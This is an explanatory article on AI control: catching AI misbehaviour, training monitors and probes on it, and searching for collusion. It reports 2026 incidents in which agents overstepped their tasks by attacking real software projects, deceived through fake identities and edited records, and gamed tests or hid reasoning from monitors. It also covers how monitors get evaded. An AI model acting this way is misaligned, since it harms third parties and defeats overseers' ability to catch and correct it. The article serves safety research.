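# Training monitors on caught AI misbehaviour and searching it for signs of collusion

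## What is a caught attempt, and what can be learned from it?

AI developers sometimes catch one of their own models deliberately doing something it should not. Besides working out what happened, they can use the record of the attempt to train and test the systems that monitor the model. They can also search the record for signs that separate copies of the model were helping one another. Both ideas come from AI control, a branch of AI safety research on how to use a model safely when it might be working against the people using it.

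A case from July 2026 illustrates what such a record contains. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, had set several models a hacking exercise in which they had to break into a simulated network and retrieve a protected piece of data. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), one agent running on Anthropic's model Mythos 5 instead targeted a real open-source software project. It submitted malicious code and used several invented online identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. On 28 July, an alert about unusual data leaving a test machine led AISI's staff to the agent's submission, and within an hour they had ended every run.

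AISI had run the exercise 122 times across seven models, and in ten of those runs it found agents taking a total of 19 actions outside the task. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions, in nine of its 43 runs according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The conditions were unusual. AISI had left internet access on and switched the developers' safety filters off, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that the exercise had no legitimate solution. In other runs the agent had everything it needed and still acted outside the task. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

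### The terms

Mythos 5 was the *policy model*, the model that does the work and whose behaviour people want to watch. A *monitor* is a system that reads a model's actions, reasoning or internal activity and flags what looks suspicious. AISI had no monitor built to follow the exercise as it ran. Its general network security raised the alarm some days after the behaviour began.

Anyone building a monitor from another AI model has to decide how capable that model should be. A weak model is unlikely to *scheme*, that is, to deliberately work against its overseers while seeming to cooperate, so it can serve as a *trusted monitor*. However, it may not understand what a much stronger model is doing. A model as capable as the policy model, often another copy of it, will understand more. But if the policy model schemes, its copy may scheme too and let misbehaviour pass, so researchers call it an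 *untrusted monitor*. A *probe* is a much smaller, simple classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, rather than its text.

Monitors and probes learn from examples, and it matters who produced them. The transcript of AISI's agent is *on-policy* for Mythos 5 because Mythos 5 generated it. A transcript in which a researcher or another model plays the attacker is *off-policy*. Until the first caught attempt, a developer has only off-policy attacks to train on.

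*Collusion* means that one instance of a model knowingly helps another to misbehave or to hide its misbehaviour, as when a monitor recognises an offence and approves it. The instances may need a *coordination signal*, which is a message, pattern or shared cue that one instance uses to show another that it should cooperate. For example, AISI came across an agent that had left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found and used what it had left behind. A signal could also be something that no human reader would notice.

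### What counts as catching a model

The usual definition of a caught attempt comes from *Catching AIs red-handed*, published in 2024 by Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI control. In it, Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris say a developer has caught a model when the developer sees it take actions that are strong direct evidence of scheming. They give the example of three instances of one model working inside an AI company. One writes code and slips a flaw into security-critical software. A second reviews the code and writes tests that carefully avoid the flaw. A third then tries to exploit the flaw and take control of a computer in the company's data centre. They expect that a developer who has found one of these actions will find the others without much difficulty.

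Under the stricter definition, the developer must find inputs on which the model is much more likely to take catastrophic actions than it would be if it were not looking for opportunities to take them. The model must also be the one the developer has deployed or is about to deploy. Catching a different model trained in a similar way could justify a shutdown or teach scientists something, but most of the practical uses of a catch depend on having the actual model.

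An odd output is far from enough to count as a caught attempt. Models make mistakes, misread instructions and occasionally produce something strange for no reason anyone can find, and a code reviewer may miss a flaw by accident. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for its customers, says that a flag means somebody should review the agent's actions, but that it does not establish that the agent went against its instructions. Greenblatt and Shlegeris want extreme confidence before anyone claims a catch, and they expect that reaching it will take a huge investigation. Without that confidence, companies would shut down over false alarms, outsiders would have no reason to believe the evidence, and any experiment built on the catch would have no sound basis.

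They also leave out several kinds of evidence that might reasonably worry a developer. Researchers sometimes train a model to misbehave so that they can study it, but this is weak evidence of whether the deployed model would. Search methods can find gibberish strings that trigger terrible behaviour, but it is hard to know whether such a string has exposed a hidden intention or just tricked the model. Slow sabotage is hard to judge because no single action is damning and the evidence builds up only over many. In Redwood Research's later *Handling schemers if shutdown is not an option* (2025), Shlegeris counts such accumulated evidence as a real way of detecting a schemer, but finds it much more confusing to reason about and mostly sets it aside.

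When a model's behaviour looks deceptive, a developer can restore the exact situation, change one detail, and run the model again as often as it likes, which no investigator can do with a person. These reruns can help the developer tell intent from incompetence, even if the model keeps its deniability as good human deceivers do. Without them, the developer could end up with many "maybe deceptive" flags and no way to resolve them.

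Both AISI and Anthropic replayed the July incident from a fixed point in the transcript. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) started just before the agent submitted its code. They edited the summary of earlier work that the agent was relying on, inserting as many as 16 statements that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, and let the agent continue in a simulation. Mythos 5 kept attacking in every sample, even in conditions where it said, when asked directly, that the attack would harm a real person. After they added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of Anthropic's own replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models.

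So the behaviour was not a sampling fluke, but it is harder to tell what the model intended. Mythos 5 often stated that the maintainer was simulated, on grounds that Järviniemi and colleagues judged invalid. For instance, it pointed to a file of instructions for AI coding tools in the project, which a human programmer who uses such tools would also have. AISI concluded that the agent did all of this to finish its assigned task. The record is therefore strong evidence of deliberate misbehaviour but much weaker evidence of scheming. Greenblatt and Shlegeris concede that a model might misbehave deliberately for reasons other than scheming, but they find most of those reasons concerning too and think that a developer is never worse off for having caught more misbehaviour.

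### Why a few examples might be enough

People who worry about AI catastrophe often point out that safety measures must work on the first critical try, since a model that escapes human control once may be impossible to recover. Greenblatt and Shlegeris observe that the model has the same problem, because a failed attempt can give its overseers new evidence that helps them make the next attempt harder. They list eight things a developer could do with a handful of caught attempts. One is to use them to train monitors, including probes and untrusted monitors. Another is to study the signals instances use to recruit each other, which Shlegeris treated separately in the 2025 essay. The rest include altering the input to see whether the model attacks again, questioning the model about what it did, checking which safeguards worked, and searching old records with a better monitor for failed attempts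 that nobody noticed.

Their arithmetic shows why improvement matters so much. Suppose a developer's safeguards catch each attempt with 99% probability, and the model succeeds in the remaining 1% of cases. If the developer learns nothing from its catches, the chance of stopping 100 attempts in a row is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%, which leaves the model a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If each catch instead halves the chance that the next attempt succeeds, the risks run 1%, 0.5%, 0.25% and so on, and their total stays below 2% however many times the model tries.

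The halving is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. If each catch cut the risk by a tenth rather than a half, the same sum over 100 attempts would come to a little under 10%. Only experiments can show how much a monitor improves per example. The sum also treats every attempt as either caught or successful, but real attempts can fail unnoticed, and the developer learns nothing from those.

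A second calculation by the same authors shows how a developer's estimate of the danger can fall after it discovers that its model is a schemer. Before the catch, the developer puts the chance that the model schemes at 25% and the chance that a scheming model escapes at some point at 10%, which gives an overall risk of 2.5%. Catching an attempt raises the chance of scheming to 100%. But the investigation shows that several safeguards would each have stopped the attempt independently, and the developer uses what it has learned to strengthen them further, so the chance of escape drops to 2%. The overall risk is now 2%, slightly lower than before. These numbers are invented, and the authors call the story optimistic. An investigation could instead reveal that the attempt came very close to working, in which case they would have the developer shut the model down.

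A scheming model might stage clumsy attempts to make its overseers complacent or to draw their effort toward the wrong safeguards. For that reason, Greenblatt and Shlegeris would never fully retire the tests in which a red team plays a competent attacker. Most of the techniques for learning from caught attempts also require people to understand what the model did, so they would not work on a vastly superhuman one.

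### Stopping first

For many people, the obvious response to catching a model in a serious attempt is to stop using it, and Greenblatt and Shlegeris start there too. They want companies to commit to this in advance, because many people will oppose it once a model is caught. Customers, for example, may have contracts that penalise the company for any interruption in service.

In the 2025 essay, Shlegeris set out the minimum a company should do when it first finds a production model scheming, with actions as egregious as a serious escape attempt. It should disclose this publicly and halt virtually all use of that model and of every other model at least as capable. It should resume using one of them only if an independent group with AI safety expertise and no conflicts of interest believes that doing so is the company's best way to reduce risk. This applies even if the company thinks it has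 found and fixed the cause. Shlegeris guesses that companies that deploy known schemers will not behave this responsibly.

That guess is much of the reason for studying the alternative. A company might carry on out of recklessness, or because it believes, perhaps correctly, that its model is needed to counter a greater danger from someone else's. Shlegeris's rough personal estimate is that continuing with the same safeguards, while exploiting every catch, would add one to five times the risk the company had already run before the first catch. Shlegeris would accept that risk only in desperate circumstances.

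The 2024 essay left out a moral question. A model that schemes against its developers is more plausibly unhappy with its situation, which makes it somewhat dubious to keep it working. Some months later, Shlegeris regretted the omission and wished he and his co-author had thought about this more before anyone used the plan.

In September 2026, OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models and then delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, according to Boston 25 News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety*. Those steps held up unreleased models, while Shlegeris's minimum would also take existing ones out of service.

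### The cases so far

The caught model was hypothetical when Greenblatt and Shlegeris wrote about it. By mid-2026 METR, a nonprofit that assesses risks from advanced AI, had collected 44 cases in which AI agents took steps clearly against their users' intentions. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* scores each case on two scales. Overreach is how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task, for instance by getting around a safeguard or using resources nobody had given it. Deception covers what the agent did to avoid detection, such as lying to the user or erasing evidence. Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. The lowest tier is for agents that stayed within the task, and the highest is for agents that resisted an active investigation or an effort to shut them down.

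Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach and deception, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. The agent did not effectively disable a monitor or erase the evidence from its logs in any of the incidents, so METR judges that routine monitoring could have caught them all.

The sample is lopsided. METR took 18 of the cases from its own tests, choosing ones it found interesting from more than 100 instances of cheating. Another 21 come from documents that Anthropic published about its models, and three come from an OpenAI blog post. Companies shared the other two anonymously. Anthropic's large share may reflect the amount it discloses as much as its models' behaviour. METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, and it cannot rule out much worse incidents that companies missed or did not disclose.

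None of those sources covers the disclosures that began in July 2026, when OpenAI revealed that its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. Anthropic searched its own records for incidents, using its model Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that a simpler scan had flagged, and found four, all from one partner's cybersecurity tests. By late September, Axios was reporting that researchers and the two companies were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, according to Common Dreams' *AI Giants Probe 'Tens of Thousands' of Security Incidents*. Few of those are likely to meet the strict definition of a catch, and it is unclear how anyone could give each one the investigation that the definition requires.

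The known cases also don't look much like the schemer of the 2024 essay. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived or overreached to finish, or to seem to have finished, but METR knew of none outside artificial scenarios that had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power. The agents were also poor at hiding what they had done. In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, Rein (2026) notes that the recent incidents left plenty of evidence in reasoning and logs, and warns developers against counting on that. An agent that can tamper with its own record can spoil the evidence before anyone learns from it, so Rein recommends that developers protect their logging systems as carefully as any other critical part of their security.

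## Why train the monitor rather than the model that misbehaved?

When a developer catches its model in a serious attempt at misbehaviour but has to keep using it, the developer can train on the record of the attempt. It can train its monitors to recognise what the model did, or train the policy model itself to stop doing it. In Redwood Research's *Prefix cache untrusted monitors* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt thinks it relatively clear that the developer should train the monitors, and much less clear that it should train the policy model. Training the policy model does look like the direct solution, since developers routinely adjust a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make unwanted outputs less likely.

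### The case against training the policy model

One of Greenblatt's worries is that training may teach the model what the safeguards are. If the developer penalises the actions it has detected, a scheming model could infer from the pattern of penalties what the developer can detect, and use that to avoid being caught next time.

Training the model might also make it more cautious. If a schemer attacks less often only because it is waiting for better opportunities, the developer catches it less often and has less to learn from. The fall in risk in Greenblatt and Shlegeris's calculation depends on the developer catching the model repeatedly. Repeated catches also help to convince people outside the company that the danger is real.

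A less obvious objection is that training can randomly change *when* the model attacks, which Greenblatt calls jitter. Suppose the developer has caught one attempt and, by altering the input and rerunning the model, has found 300 variants in which the model also attacks. The developer starts training the policy model on them in ten batches of 30, and after each batch the training algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the attacks in that batch less likely. But a careful schemer attacks very rarely, so whether it attacks may depend on fine details of the input and of its own weights, and the first small adjustment might be enough to stop it attacking on the other 270 variants. Those recorded attacks would then be off-policy, meaning they came from an earlier version of the model, and lowering the probability of something the model has already stopped doing teaches it very little. The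 model may still be a schemer, and it may now attack on inputs that the developer has never seen.

Training a monitor on the same 300 variants avoids the problem because only the monitor's weights change. All the variants remain accurate examples of the policy model's behaviour, so the developer can reuse them as often as it likes.

The developer could instead update the policy model after every new catch, before the example goes out of date. This would not help with variants, which all arrive together, or with old attempts that the developer finds in its logs only after its monitors have improved. Greenblatt presents jitter as a possibility rather than something anyone has measured, and is also unsure how much training on variants would add.

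Each update to a model also makes its users switch to one that behaves slightly differently, which can break their workflows. Greenblatt notes that this has been a big practical objection to continual training. *Model Organisms of Collusion* (2026), an experiment in correcting colluding monitors, adds that further training can weaken a large model's abilities or introduce faults that are hard to spot before its developer redeploys it.

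### The case for training it

Greenblatt's reasons for training the policy model instead are also strong. A capable monitor is expensive to run on everything the policy model produces. A developer that cannot afford this has to rely on probes and small trusted monitors, which may be too weak to recognise an attack even after training on examples of it. Training the policy model on the same few examples might remove the behaviour altogether.

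Monitoring also can't address some kinds of misbehaviour. A model might sabotage research too subtly for any human to confirm, or *sandbag* (deliberately do worse than it can). Even if a monitor flagged the right piece of work, the developer could not tell the flag from a false alarm. Suppose a model both tries to escape and sandbags on safety research. A monitor trained on the escape attempts will catch more of them, but it won't address the sandbagging. Training the policy model against escaping might change whatever motivates both behaviours.

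Finally, having no hostile model is safer than monitoring one. A monitor can fail at random on the one occasion that matters, but this poses no danger if the model would no longer attack. Greenblatt's compromise, a monitor that reuses the policy model's memory of what it did, would provide some of these benefits, but Greenblatt doubts that it could provide them all.

In the 2025 essay on handling schemers, Shlegeris guessed that 10 to 1,000 caught escape attempts would probably give a developer enough data to mostly resolve the risk from such attempts, either by training the policy model or by "something fancier". But Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* treats the effectiveness of such training as an open question and proposes a test using *reward hacking*, in which a model earns its reward through a trick rather than by doing the task. Researchers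 would collect examples from a model that sometimes does this and see how well they could train it out. If that took a huge number of examples, there would be little reason to expect a handful to remove scheming.

### What survives the training

If the training stops the monitor from raising alarms, the developer has either a model that no longer schemes or one that schemes in ways the monitor misses. *When should we train against a scheming monitor?* uses a simple framework to derive a condition under which such training is worth the risk.

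It sorts the models that a training process might produce into three groups: aligned models, weak schemers that the monitor can detect, and strong schemers that it cannot. Suppose their probabilities, *A*, *W* and *S*, are 60%, 30% and 10%. If training removes every weak schemer and does nothing else, the other two probabilities grow proportionally. The chance of an aligned model rises from 60% to about 86%, but the chance of a strong schemer also rises, from 10% to about 14%.

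The hope is that training also favours aligned models over strong schemers. Let *R* be the factor by which it multiplies the ratio of aligned models to strong schemers. The chance of a strong schemer after training is then *S* / (*S* + *RA*), which is no higher than before as long as *R* is at least 1 + *W*/*A*. With the numbers above, *R* must be at least 1.5. If the developer finds detectable schemers more often among its candidate models, *R* must be higher, even though the developer also has more examples to train on.

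Nobody knows how to measure *R* well. One could train against some monitors and test with others, but only if the monitors fail in different ways, and a commenter on the post doubted that anyone has enough monitors that do. The commenter advised keeping monitors as far from training as possible, because training against a monitor destroys its value as a measuring instrument. The reply was that this goes too far for problems like sandbagging, where each instance does little harm and seeing the same failure repeatedly is not much use. The framework also describes the mix of models that a training process produces, so it cannot predict what will happen to a particular model the developer has already caught.

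*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* summarises a toy example from Matt MacDermott that suggests another way to use the monitor. In it, 90 of 100 training methods produce misaligned models and 10 produce aligned ones. A test passes 90% of the aligned models and fails 90% of the misaligned ones, but a model can easily learn to get around it. If the developer trains every model to pass, they all pass, and still only 10% are aligned. If the developer instead discards the models that fail, without training any to pass, the models have no chance to learn to get around the test. That leaves 9 aligned models and 9 misaligned ones, so half are aligned.

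In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model, according to the company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The model had begun addressing notes to a "reviewer", even on tasks that had never mentioned one, and was adding excessive caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic returned to a version from before the model had learned these habits and changed the tasks that had taught them. This was practical only because the company noticed so early. A developer that catches its model after release would have far more training to redo, and may not know where in that training the problem began.

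### Experiments with monitors as training signals

A developer that trains its model on one thoroughly investigated attempt knows that the attempt was bad. During ordinary training, however, a model produces too many outputs for people to check, so a monitor has to judge them, and the model may learn to produce whatever the monitor approves. Two studies from late 2026 tested what happens in that case, using reward hacking, which is easier to produce and verify than scheming.

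In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, using reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded according to the results. They used three kinds of task, each with a loophole. In the coding task, the model could overwrite the tests that graded its work. In a medical chat, it could earn a partial reward by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. When writing biographies, it could make up facts to seem more detailed. The model discovered all three tricks by itself. In the coding experiments, Wong and colleagues penalised the model whenever a monitor flagged its answer. One monitor was a probe and the other was a much larger language model acting as a judge. They repeated each experiment ten times with the training data in a different order.

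Most runs still ended in reward hacking. The judge became easier to fool as training went on, because the model learned to make its cheating look innocent. The probe failed at first because the model drifted toward kinds of cheating that the probe had never detected well. Later the model's internal activity also changed, so the probe missed cheating it would have caught at the start. This second failure is more worrying because it could also make other tools that read the model's internals less reliable.

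For comparison, Wong and colleagues built artificial monitors that were given the right answer but returned the wrong verdict at random some of the time. Those that were right 90% or even 70% of the time did as well as, or better than, real monitors that were at least as accurate before training. This is because a real monitor makes the same kinds of mistake repeatedly, so a model can learn to cheat in the ways it misses, which isn't possible when the mistakes are random. With the 90% monitor, Wong and colleagues calculated that cheating earned an average reward of 0.8 and an honest attempt about 1.25, and no particular way of cheating would improve the odds.

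Their other results bear more directly on what a developer should do after a catch:

- When the model learned to fool the judge, the judge's accuracy on its outputs fell by 43%. The accuracy of three other judges, none of which had played any part in the training, fell by 30–34%. Training a policy model against one monitor can therefore damage monitors that the developer was keeping in reserve.
- A probe trained on the model's own cheating prevented reward hacking completely when they repeated the same three training runs that had supplied its examples. It also suppressed cheating in seven new runs, but there the model's internal activity shifted away from what the probe could detect, about as much as it had with the original probe. The good behaviour gave no sign of this.
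- Stronger penalties suppressed more cheating but encouraged more evasion. At the strongest setting, 40% of runs collapsed into giving only wrong answers. Dropping the flagged answers from training instead of penalising them stopped the shift in internal activity under the probe, but the model still exploited the probe's existing blind spots.

Wong and colleagues got better results by making the monitors more sensitive and the problems easier, using a more capable judge, and having the probe drop answers rather than penalise them. In the medical chat, these changes brought agreement with wrong diagnoses down to the level of a model trained without the loophole. In the biographies, the improved judge stopped the excess invention, while the improved probe reduced it only slightly. These results come from one small model that did not reason before answering, on tasks whose loopholes the researchers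 already knew.

Even when a monitor stops flagging a model's behaviour, that may tell the developer little. Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, trained Llama-3.1-8B, another open model, on programming problems. The model could see one test for each problem, and a few more were hidden, so it could cheat by writing code that passed only the visible test. Two of their monitors estimated how early in its reasoning the model had settled on its final answer, since a cheating model could do so almost immediately. Before training, these monitors ranked a cheating answer as more suspicious than an honest one about three times in four.

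Zhou and Tao ran three training runs with each of the two monitors. All six ended with a typical suspicion score of zero, but the model was cheating on 9–16% of its answers in three runs and 88–94% in the other three, almost as often as a model trained with no monitor (98%). Runs with the same monitor differed only in their random starting conditions, and only the hidden tests showed which had gone wrong. A third monitor, a probe, also gave scores near zero while the model cheated on at least 95% of its answers, but Zhou and Tao had read it at a different point in the text from where they had validated it. This result illustrates how a monitor can break without anyone noticing, but it doesn't test whether probes work. Three runs per monitor are too few to show how often each outcome occurs, and the study's penalty made a score of zero easy to reach.

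The post *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* collects several experiments that went better. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, trained models using a lie detector that read their internal activity. When the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies, the models learned to evade it and lied more than 85% of the time. When it caught more than about 80%, they became mostly honest and lied less than 25% of the time. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to slip flaws into code without alerting a monitor. The model got better at this when only its code or only its reasoning was monitored, but not when both were. Some monitors are therefore good enough to train against, but it is hard to know in advance which ones. Wong and colleagues' judges all scored about the same before training and then performed very differently. The post recommends training against several different monitors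 and holding others back for testing, and it recommends this more strongly for reward hacking than for scheming.

These experiments all applied a monitor's verdicts repeatedly during training, which gives a model much more opportunity to learn what the monitor misses than training on a few caught attempts and then stopping would. They are strong evidence against keeping a monitor permanently in the training loop, but weaker evidence against a brief correction.

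After the incidents of July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both combined monitoring with training. Anthropic built a classifier that watches for models trying to break out of their test environments, and a separate version for use during training, modified to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes wider monitoring of models' reasoning, along with new training that rewards models for stopping safely when a task is broken and teaches them to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. This training is for later models, and OpenAI quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible for the incident.

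### Grading the reasoning by accident

A developer can also train against a monitor without meaning to. Many monitors read a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. If that reasoning affects the model's reward, the model may learn to leave incriminating thoughts out of it. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore try to keep the reasoning away from the graders that score a model's work in training, though both have failed at times.

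OpenAI built a system to detect this mistake, ran it over past training runs and found that some graders had been given the reasoning of models it had since released. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* assesses OpenAI's investigation of the harm. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5% of the training examples. OpenAI thought the harm was small for two main reasons. Giving graders the reasoning made no easily measured difference to their scores, and OpenAI's measure of how well monitors can read a model's reasoning stayed fairly constant through the affected training. OpenAI also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on that measure, but it did not do the same for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

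Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed, and judged that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the discovery would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern is about effects too small for OpenAI's methods to detect. Suppose a model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected examples, and the grader penalised it only in those cases. That would be about 15 examples in every million, which OpenAI's two checks could both miss. But companies now train models at such a large scale that even this small fraction could exceed the amount of training in most published experiments on the subject. The model might learn to stop mentioning its goals while still having them. The reviewer put the chance that the models had learned some such suppression at roughly 3%, with a question mark.

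OpenAI had also run experiments that deliberately put pressure on models' reasoning, nearly all with more affected examples than any of the released models had. Several properties of the reasoning stayed the same. The reviewer found this compelling for those properties, but a rare admission of bad motives might disappear faster than a tendency to sound confident, for example. Even in the bad scenario, the model's reasoning would probably still reveal an attempt to do something damaging. But the developer would have lost early evidence that the model had bad goals, and later models might inherit the problem if the company trained them on its outputs.

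Anthropic's exposure was larger. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error gave the reward function access to about 8% of the chains of thought in Mythos's training, and the same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. In April 2026, Anthropic froze all changes to its training environments for about a month while it rebuilt the system behind them. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments for various faults.

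### Training a model to report itself

A middle course is to train the policy model but leave its goals alone. Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026), in *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, published on OpenAI's alignment blog, taught models to call a tool named report_scheming whenever they did something covert. They wanted reporting to be an automatic part of misbehaving, so that it would be hard for a model to misbehave without reporting it. They compare this with jailbreaks, which have proved hard to prevent because they exploit a model's strong tendency to continue a pattern.

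The researchers created 45 artificial work environments in which a model had a main task from a user and secret instructions to also pursue a harmful side task. These produced about 400 contrast pairs for each model. A labeller who could see the secret instructions identified each action that served the side task, and the researchers inserted a call to the reporting tool alongside it. They then trained the model to imitate the edited records.

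Lee and colleagues tested self-reporting in 15 different environments, where the agents typically took about twice as many actions. Their main measure was the share of runs in which an attack succeeded undetected. Self-reporting cut this from 56% to 6% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, from 33% to 14% for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, and from 41% to 9% for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The models almost never reported themselves when they had done nothing wrong. Self-reporting also beat a separate GPT-4.1 monitor, even though they let that monitor wrongly flag 5% of innocent runs. Monitors trained on the same data still did worse than self-reporting.

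The advantage over the monitor was greatest when each action looked normal by itself, such as when an agent hid a flaw in ordinary code or kept choosing one supplier's expensive flights. The monitor did as well or better when an action was plainly suspicious, such as downloading malware. The two methods often caught different attacks, so a developer would catch more by using both.

This kind of training avoids some of Greenblatt's objections. The trained models still attacked when instructed to, so the developer would keep catching their attacks and learning from them. The models also kept their general abilities. By contrast, when Lee and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to ignore the secret instructions, its compliance with ordinary, harmless system instructions also fell, from 97% to 4%.

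However, the models in the main tests misbehaved because somebody had told them to. In a further test without such instructions, the model managed a company's email, learned that an executive wanted to replace it, and had the chance to respond with blackmail or by leaking secrets. Self-reporting carried over to this situation, and more training examples made it carry over better. That is encouraging, but the scenario was still artificial and made misbehaviour an obvious choice. When the researchers ran an automated search for instructions that would defeat each defence, no single defence held up fully. Combining self-reporting with a monitor was the most robust approach.

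A model that was really scheming would also have a reason to resist being trained to report itself. Greenblatt thinks that doing this training with examples other than the model's own real attempts is potentially reasonable, but that a coherent model with long-term goals of its own would probably still cover for itself when it mattered. It could learn to report the staged offences and keep quiet about the real ones. Lee and colleagues are relying on the habit of reporting being too strong for that, which nobody has tested on a model that was actually scheming. A caught attempt would provide an example of an offence that the model committed without instructions, but the developer would have only one such example, whereas Lee and colleagues had about 400 pairs.

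## How is one caught attempt turned into a set of examples?

One transcript is very little to train a monitor on, but a developer can rerun the model that produced it to generate many related examples, then match them with innocent ones. AISI and Anthropic did part of this with the July 2026 attack on the open-source project. They wanted to understand why Mythos 5 had attacked, but a developer building a training set would have to take most of the same steps.

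### Preserving the record

The developer first has to keep the exact version of the model that misbehaved, since even a slightly different one might not attack in the same situation. The product's name is not enough to identify that version. For example, one of the four incidents that Anthropic assessed in September 2026 involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

The developer also needs everything the model could see when it acted. On a long task, this differs from the full transcript because an agent can take in only a limited amount of text, so its software periodically replaces earlier work with a summary, which is called compaction. When Järviniemi and colleagues compacted the July transcript in the usual way, the summary misleadingly described real people as "personas" and parts of the environment as simulated. They made this wording neutral before running any replays, so even their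 baseline differed slightly from what the usual process produces.

A developer can use tool records, meaning the commands an agent ran and the responses it got, to replay an attempt safely. In its replays, UK AISI used a simulator with no internet access to produce realistic responses based on the original transcripts, and never carried out the commands that models issued. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

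The record should also include the model's reasoning. METR tested monitors on MALT, its collection of 10,919 agent transcripts, and found that access to the reasoning made little difference for detecting reward hacking, which shows up in the agent's code, but was key for detecting sandbagging, which often leaves no sign in the output. The developer should also compare the transcript with logs that the agent could not alter, in case the agent falsified the transcript.

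The developer can recompute the model's activations if it has the exact weights and the full text, by running the text through the model again. Doing this for all ordinary traffic, which may contain undetected earlier attempts, would take a lot of computation. Redwood Research suggests saving a small sample of activations instead, from one layer of the model at one position in every 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words). It estimates that the sample would take about 25 times as much storage as the text. The developer could then apply each new probe to old traffic without rerunning the model.

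### Checking that the act was deliberate

A developer can easily get this wrong, as Anthropic did. On 30 July 2026, it disclosed three incidents, separate from AISI's, in which Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. It described the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models had regularly called the real internet a simulation. In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation and said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said.

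The worst of these incidents also involved Mythos 5, which had uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic showed each tool response from the incident to separate copies of the model, without the earlier context. These copies were much more likely than the original agent to take the responses as evidence that the system was real. The model also admitted possible harm more readily when Anthropic told it that no outside observer would see its answers. When Anthropic reran the attack with clearer evidence that the internet was real, the model acknowledged more risk but behaved much the same, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

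Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that it was attacking a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, because it shared a name with the fictional target. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. The model had still been reckless, but its transcript is a weaker example of deliberate misbehaviour than the one from Mythos 5. In the third incident, an internal research model stopped as soon as it realised that its target was real, but it usually carried on when Anthropic reran the scenario.

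For the AISI incident, Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 clearly invalid reasons that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For instance, Mythos 5 sometimes cited the environment's 2026 dates, although Anthropic had released the model in June of that year. If these were ordinary mistakes, some should have supported the opposite conclusion, but the researchers found no clearly invalid argument that the maintainer was real. Mythos 5 also made invalid arguments that the maintainer was simulated more often than less capable Anthropic models did. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning". They acknowledge that much of their evidence comes from the model's own reasoning and answers, which they have no clear way to verify.

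### Finding the first bad step

Most of a long agent transcript is ordinary work, and the runs in Anthropic's incidents each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of it. If the developer labels a whole transcript as misbehaviour, a monitor trained on it may learn to flag the ordinary work too.

If a transcript is labelled only as a whole, a monitor can seem to have caught misbehaviour when it actually flagged something else. Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026) showed this in *StepShield*, a collection of coding-agent transcripts in which they marked the first step where each misbehaving agent broke the rules. They counted a monitor's first alarm as timely if it came at that step or within the next three. A monitor using 847 fixed text patterns raised an alarm in 86% of the bad transcripts, but only 23% of those alarms were timely, compared with 24% for alarms raised at random. Over three-quarters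 of the monitor's alarms came before the agent had done anything wrong, so it had mostly flagged innocent code in transcripts where the agent later misbehaved.

Four annotators with security backgrounds reviewed the transcripts, and a senior colleague settled disagreements. The annotators' agreement on the first bad step was 0.82, on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. But these transcripts averaged only about 13 steps, and the people who built them had chosen where the violation would occur. It would be harder to agree on the first bad step in a real attack that developed over many hours.

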